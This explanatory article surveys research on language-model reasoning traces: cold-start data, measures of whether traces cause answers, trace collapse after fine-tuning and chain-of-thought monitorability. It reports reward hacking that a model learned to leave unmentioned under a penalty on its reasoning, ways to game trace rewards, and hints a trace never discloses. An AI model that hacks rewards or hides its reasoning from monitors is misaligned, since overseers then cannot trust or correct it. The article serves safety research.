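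Qwen2.5-VL-7B used reflective phrases before any reinforcement learning. The researchers sampled 16 responses to each question in a mathematics benchmark from this model and from MM-Eureka, which Meng and colleagues had trained from it without cold-start data, and searched them for phrases such as "re-check". MM-Eureka used the phrases about twice as often. Its responses containing them were correct 18.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% for the original model, even though MM-Eureka was more accurate overall.

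Models may write such phrases mostly on hard questions, so this doesn't prove that reflection makes answers worse. It also doesn't contradict the Countdown results, because Gandhi and colleagues used a language model to look for actual checks and changes of approach, while a keyword search also counts phrases when no useful work accompanies them.

### Hard problems without images

The benefit of a cold start also depends on the model. In the same study, it improved on GRPO alone by 2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.6 for the 7-billion-parameter model. A stronger model might benefit more from harder examples.

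Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ReVisual-R1*, found some support for this idea. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on samples of 40,000 traces from four existing datasets. Two of the datasets contained questions with images, including the one Huang and colleagues built for Vision-R1. The other two contained only text. The text traces improved the model more, even on questions with images.

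The researchers then gave another reasoning model 100 questions from the Vision-R1 dataset and from DeepMath, one of the text datasets. It solved 96% of the Vision-R1 questions, using an average of 821 tokens, and 75% of the DeepMath questions, using an average of 8,208. The text questions were much harder, and their difficulty may matter more than their lack of images. Hard questions with images would have been a useful comparison.

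Chen and colleagues used about 283,000 text traces for the cold start of their final model, which raised the average score on six benchmarks with images from 34.4 to 47.1. Ordinary GRPO on questions with images then lowered the score to 45.1, while a modified version that left out responses with almost no advantage and favoured those with large advantages raised it to 47.7. Further reinforcement learning on text brought it to 49.6.

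The cold start accounted for almost 13 of the 15 points gained. In this project it taught the model much of its ability, while the 1,000 Countdown traces mainly prepared Llama to learn from rewards. The right amount of data depends partly on whether a developer wants it to teach ability or to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues compared only training sequences that began with the cold start, so their results don't show how much the model could have gained without one.

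### The cost of more imitation

More examples can also narrow what a model does well. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* compares two ways to continue training after a cold start, both using mathematics. In one, the model imitated traces from the finished Skywork-R1V3. In the other, it went through reinforcement learning. Skywork AI tested both on MathVista, which covers mathematics with images, and on the broader MMMU:

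| Training after the cold start | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3 | 68.1 |
| More supervised fine-tuning | 75.9 | 65.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 74.5 |

More imitation raised the mathematics score by 4.6 points but lowered the broader score by 2.7, while reinforcement learning raised both by about 6 points. Both models wrote in the style of a reasoning model, so someone reading a few responses might not have noticed the difference. Skywork AI concludes that reinforcement learning produced an ability that generalises, while imitation mostly produced the style.

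That conclusion is broad for a single comparison. Traces from a wider range of subjects might have prevented the loss on MMMU, and the logic puzzles that Shrestha and colleagues used improved scores well outside logic. But their model hadn't yet learned to write long traces, while Skywork's had. Once a model has learned this from a cold start, it may learn less from more examples in one subject, and those examples may be more likely to distort its other knowledge.

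A model can also learn to repeat false statements from its examples, such as Skywork-R1V3's statement that it couldn't see the image. Its accuracy was 26 points lower on the 47 MMMU questions where it wrote this. Even if the statement caused the entire difference, it would account for only about 12 wrong answers on the 900 questions.

Keeping only traces with correct final answers couldn't reliably remove the statement, because a trace could contain it and still reach the right answer. The statement never appeared in Skywork-R1V3's final answers, so a user who read only those wouldn't have known about it.

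## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

A reasoning trace helps a reader check a model only if the answer depends on the trace and the reader can follow it. Suppose a model answers 47 to the question about multiples of 3 and 5. If it had settled on 47 before writing the trace, a clear explanation of the overlap doesn't show how it got the answer, which might have come from a hint in the prompt that the trace never mentions. If the answer does depend on the trace, but the trace reads "33, 20, fix, done", a reader can't check how the model corrected for the overlap.

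Accuracy and response length don't reveal either problem. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues at Stanford measured both directly in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026). They trained small instruction-tuned models with GRPO, using a format instruction nearly identical to DeepSeek's and rewarding only the answer.

### Cutting the trace short

Their first measure is the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). After the model has written a trace of *T* tokens and an answer, the researchers keep only the first *k* tokens and force the model to answer at that point. They record the probability *p_k* that it gives the same answer as before, and compare it with *p_T*, the probability after the whole trace. The comparison uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Each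 distribution here has two outcomes, giving this answer or giving another. The score is the average over every cutting point:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Suppose a trace has 100 tokens, and the probability of answering 47 stays at 5% until the model finds the overlap at token 80, then jumps to 95%. With natural logarithms, the divergence between 5% and 95% is about 0.49, so the trace scores about 0.40. If the model instead writes only a generic sentence, and the probability of answering 47 was already 93% at the start, the score is almost zero.

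The average may understate the importance of the long, self-checking traces that cold-start data often teaches. If the model found the overlap at token 20 and spent the other 80 tokens confirming it, the score would be only 0.10, even though the trace produced the answer.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace contains enough to reach an answer. The researchers delete the model's answer from the trace so that the verifier, GPT-4o-mini, can't copy it. They then have the verifier follow the trace without adding anything, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. A trace with counts of 33 and 20 and an overlap of six should lead to 47 both times. A trace containing only "I need to count the numbers divisible by 3 or 5" gives the verifier no calculation to follow.

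Yu and colleagues describe this second measure as permissive because a trace can score 1 with some of the steps missing. Taken literally, the rule would also give 1 if the verifier returned "no answer found" both times, but vague traces scored near zero, which suggests that this was uncommon. A low score is therefore more informative than a high one. Scores from GPT-4.1-mini correlated at 0.97 with the originals, so the choice of verifier made little difference.

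### What training did on 40 tasks

The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises whose answers a program can check. The researchers picked 40 tasks where Qwen2.5-3B, the main model, had some success but could still improve. They trained it separately on each task, with 20,000 examples and up to 1,024 tokens for the trace.

Training improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance was below 0.1 after training, which means the answer was largely determined before the model wrote the trace.

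The traces show the difference. On a geometry task, the trained model calculated slopes and line equations, then the point where the lines met. On a task that involved rotating, mirroring and cropping a grid of numbers, it became more accurate while its traces shrank to a general plan with no intermediate grids. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-3B's whole trace by the end of training on a number-placement puzzle was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from the prompt.

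To test whether the traces helped, the researchers trained another copy of Qwen2.5-3B on each task to answer directly. The copy that reasoned was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the direct one on tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, and 18 points more accurate where either had ended high. These differences quantify what Zhou and colleagues saw when their model improved at questions about images while writing trivial traces.

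Scores after training also correlated with scores before it, at 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency, so a model that began with vague traces tended to end with them. One would expect this if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviors a model already has.

Causal importance and sufficiency both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the other tasks, sufficiency fell 63% of the time. Question difficulty may partly explain the difference. A model may be able to rotate a small grid without writing anything down, but it probably can't solve a long competition problem that way. When Yu and colleagues trained on the most difficult level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

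The 40-task result may not apply to much larger models. The researchers tested models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, mostly on puzzles. The smallest model ended with low scores on most tasks. In the largest, sufficiency generally rose during training, but causal importance still finished near zero on some tasks.

### Starting with two traces, or 512

Yu and colleagues then chose eight tasks on which both measures had finished near zero, including the grid task, a small Sudoku and counting the ones in a binary number. They had OpenAI's o3-mini write example traces, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of them before running the same reinforcement learning. During fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate only the text inside the think tags, not the final answers.

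These are the approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning:

| Example traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples but kept improving with the larger sets of examples, reaching roughly 50 to 63%. On the grid task, the model trained on 64 examples now wrote out the grid after each operation, so a reader could check every step.

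The two traces probably taught the model that a trace should contain actual steps, which gave reinforcement learning something useful to reinforce. Two examples are hardly enough to teach a model how to solve Sudoku. This result is some of the best evidence for cold-start data in an instruction-tuned model, because the control got the same prompt and reinforcement learning, and the benefit wasn't limited to accuracy.

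The gain in sufficiency came partly from how the examples were written, though. o3-mini was prompted to explain its work as a teacher would and to make sure a verifier could reach the same answer. Examples full of doubt and abandoned attempts might not have the same effect. The eight tasks were also the ones where the format instruction had worked worst, so the benefit on a typical task is probably smaller.

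*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports similar evidence from experiments with few questions, unreliable rewards, or rewards based on the model's own outputs. Llama models that failed to learn under these conditions had low "reasoning faithfulness" beforehand. Fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B on reasoning traces raised its faithfulness and let it generalise from what it learned. Further pretraining followed by fine-tuning without traces failed, although it used the same amount of compute. The content of the supervised examples therefore seems to matter, not just the extra training.

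### Rewarding the content of the trace

Cold-start data isn't the only remedy. Yu and colleagues also tried adding one of their two measures to the reward, without any expert traces:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\mathrm{CIR}$$

A weight of 1 worked best for either. To save computation, they estimated causal importance from ten cutting points instead of every token.

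This kind of reward can still distinguish responses after all of them use the tags. Suppose eight tagged responses all answer 47, and a verifier can follow four of the traces. With the sufficiency reward, four responses score 2 and four score 1, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. The model learns to write traces like the four the verifier can follow, even on a question it always gets right.

Rewarding either measure generally improved both, and final accuracy stayed about the same. In runs with the causal importance reward, accuracy rose more slowly at first. The traces contained more concrete steps and calculations, but their vocabulary was less varied than after fine-tuning on expert traces.

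A model could game the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, since the verifier would then have the question both times. The researchers checked for this with a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question, and the traces still improved. A model could also game causal importance by delaying the decisive step until the end. The increase in concrete steps suggests the model did more than that, but later experiments should test for this delay.

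These rewards don't contain any information about how to solve the task. When the model almost never got the right answer, the rewards made its traces clearer but didn't reliably raise accuracy. Example traces are more useful in that case because they can also show the model a method.

### Google's accidental penalty

Training pressure on a model's written reasoning can also make it less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. A model reward hacks when it gets a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that recognises the tests instead of solving the problem.

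Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks in which the model didn't mention what it was doing rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

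If the number of hacks grew in proportion to those features, hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about a tenth. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the traces for mentions of hacking would have thought hacking was declining.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the system that assigned the penalty. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused them to disappear in the first one.

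A reward for using tags doesn't push the model to hide its reasoning, because it doesn't depend on the trace's content. The rewards that Yu and colleagues used do depend on content, but they favour traces that disclose how the model got its answer, whereas Google's penalty discouraged disclosure. Whether a reward encourages or discourages disclosure matters more than whether it depends on the trace's content. However, a developer who trains on any measure of trace quality can no longer use that measure as an independent check.

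### How later fine-tuning can remove the trace

A model may also stop writing reasoning traces after its developers finish training it. Companies often adapt open models to their own work by fine-tuning them on questions and answers, and most of this data contains no traces. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested how such fine-tuning affects four small reasoning models.

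The researchers fine-tuned each model for three passes through a set of chemistry questions whose answers included explanations but no separate trace. During training, they tested the models on new chemistry questions, the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, and programming. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty, and clearly separate from the answer.

Developers have to decide how to format an example that has no trace. They can put an empty pair of think tags before the answer, or leave the tags out. The table shows how often each model still wrote a valid trace after training with its own default format:

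| Model | Default format | Chemistry | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Empty tags | 0% | 60% |
| Llama-R1-8B | No tags | 0% | 58% |
| Nemotron-7B | No tags | 0% | About 100% |
| Olmo-3-7B | No tags | About 60% | 45% |

After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B stopped producing valid reasoning traces on chemistry, even as their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. Testing only the answers would have made the fine-tuning look successful.

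On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B answered 80% of questions correctly overall and 98% when it wrote a valid trace, which implies roughly 53% without one. The model may have skipped its trace on particular kinds of question, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much reasoning helped. But it suggests that the model could still reason well and had become less likely to do so.

The default format was often the worse choice. Llama-R1-8B kept valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions and all GSM8K questions when the examples contained empty tags. Qwen3-8B did better without the empty tags. Olmo-3-7B mostly failed differently, by starting traces it didn't finish, and most of these stopped before the token limit.

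A simple fix is to use empty tags but mask them, like the question in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The empty trace stays in the model's context, but the model isn't trained to write one. For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, this preserved most valid traces on GSM8K and programming, and many more than before on chemistry. But Qwen3-8B learned less chemistry, with best scores of 44 to 47% under two kinds of masking, compared with 55% after training on new traces from GPT-5-mini.

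New traces weren't a dependable fix either. They kept Llama-R1-8B's rate of valid traces near 100% on every test, but Olmo-3-7B's rate fell to 22% on GSM8K. Later training can evidently remove a habit that a model learned from cold-start data, and the fix has to be tested on each model.

Twist and colleagues' test checks only the structure of a trace. "I need to count the numbers divisible by 3 or 5" would pass, and so would a polished explanation that had no effect on the answer. In a small audit, traces that were still valid after fine-tuning were correct about as often as valid traces from before it, but the researchers note that this doesn't show that the traces contributed to the answers.

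### A natural voice and unearned trust

Cold-start data usually makes traces more pleasant to read, which can mislead people. DeepSeek's researchers warned of this about the first-person style they had engineered for DeepSeek-R1. A sentence such as "Wait, I've counted 15 twice" reads like someone noticing a mistake, but in a cold-start example, an annotator or another model may have rewritten it with the whole solution already available.

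The fine-tuned model might still use the sentence to correct itself. To find out, a researcher could cut the trace just before "Wait" and force an answer. If the answer is 53, the correction probably mattered, but if it is already 47, the sentence was only stylistic. The wording would be the same in either case, so a reader can't tell from how thoughtful the trace sounds whether the model used the sentence.

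Zero RL can produce persuasive traces too. The trillion-parameter model in *Ring-Zero* began to divide its reasoning into numbered steps without being told to. Its developers had a language model compare these traces with those of four other strong models on 90 AIME problems, judging them on coherence, explicit logical links, and avoidance of made-up claims. They conclude that human readers find the numbered structure easier to follow, but they based this on the language model's judgments. A clear layout also doesn't show that the answer depended on the steps.

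### Which method leaves traces easier to monitor?

No study published in 2026 appears to have trained the same base model with and without cold-start data and then compared how well an overseer could monitor the resulting models. Yu and colleagues' experiments on example traces come closest, but they started with instruction-tuned models and measured whether traces were useful, not whether a monitor could catch misbehaviour.

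Monitoring studies usually add something to the prompt and test whether the trace shows its influence. A researcher might add the hint that the answer is 53. When the model then answers 53, a second model, called the monitor, reads the trace and judges whether the hint was responsible. A common score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags by the share of other answers that it does not flag. If these shares are 80% and 90%, the score is 0.72.

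Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, used this kind of score to follow two models through reinforcement learning. Both had already had a cold start, so the results can't show what a cold start contributes, but the training that follows it made a large difference. Most of the improvement in monitorability came in the first 300 steps. Training on science questions improved it little, while training on requests with explicit conditions, alone or in a mix, worked well. When the researchers added such requests after 600 steps of other training, the best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.42 to 0.57 for the smaller model.

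Better task performance didn't reliably make a model easier to monitor. Raising the response limit from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens during mathematics training slightly improved performance but lowered the average monitoring score from 0.36 to 0.29. The score was 0.21 after training on hard problems, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. This is awkward for developers because longer limits and harder questions are two of the usual ways to encourage reasoning without cold-start data.

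Xiong and colleagues also found that models that were easier to monitor tended to pay more attention to the prompt, and less to their own reasoning, while answering. A model might therefore mention a hint in its trace without using the trace to decide, which is a reason to be cautious about the score. As a check, the researchers altered the conclusion at the end of a trace to see whether the answer would change to match. The two tests mostly agreed for Qwen3-4B, but for the smaller model the agreement varied by subject.

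The score has a statistical weakness as well, because a model might have answered 53 without the hint. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, worked out how much this matters. Suppose the model answers 53 in 20% of attempts without the hint and 50% with it. Then at least 60% of the hinted 53s wouldn't have happened otherwise:

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1} = \frac{0.5 - 0.2}{0.5} = 0.6$$

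If the monitor flags 70% of all the hinted 53s, the share it catches of those that the hint caused lies between

$$\frac{0.7 + 0.6 - 1}{0.6} = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min\left(1, \frac{0.7}{0.6}\right) = 1$$

The monitor could be catching all of them or only half. A common version of the score uses the higher figure, so it can make a model look easier to monitor than it is.

Fu and colleagues then trained models to describe how such additions affected them. They tried supervised fine-tuning on suitable traces, reinforcement learning with a reward based on a monitor's judgments, and a method in which a copy of the model with extra guidance corrects the model's own responses. All three generally improved both the upper and lower scores, with some exceptions. In a test with hints on logic problems, for example, the third method raised Qwen3.5-4B's upper score by 12 points but reduced its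 lower score by 6. Imitation and rewards can therefore both make traces more revealing when developers aim for that, but the experiment doesn't show which would do so as a side effect of ordinary training in mathematics.
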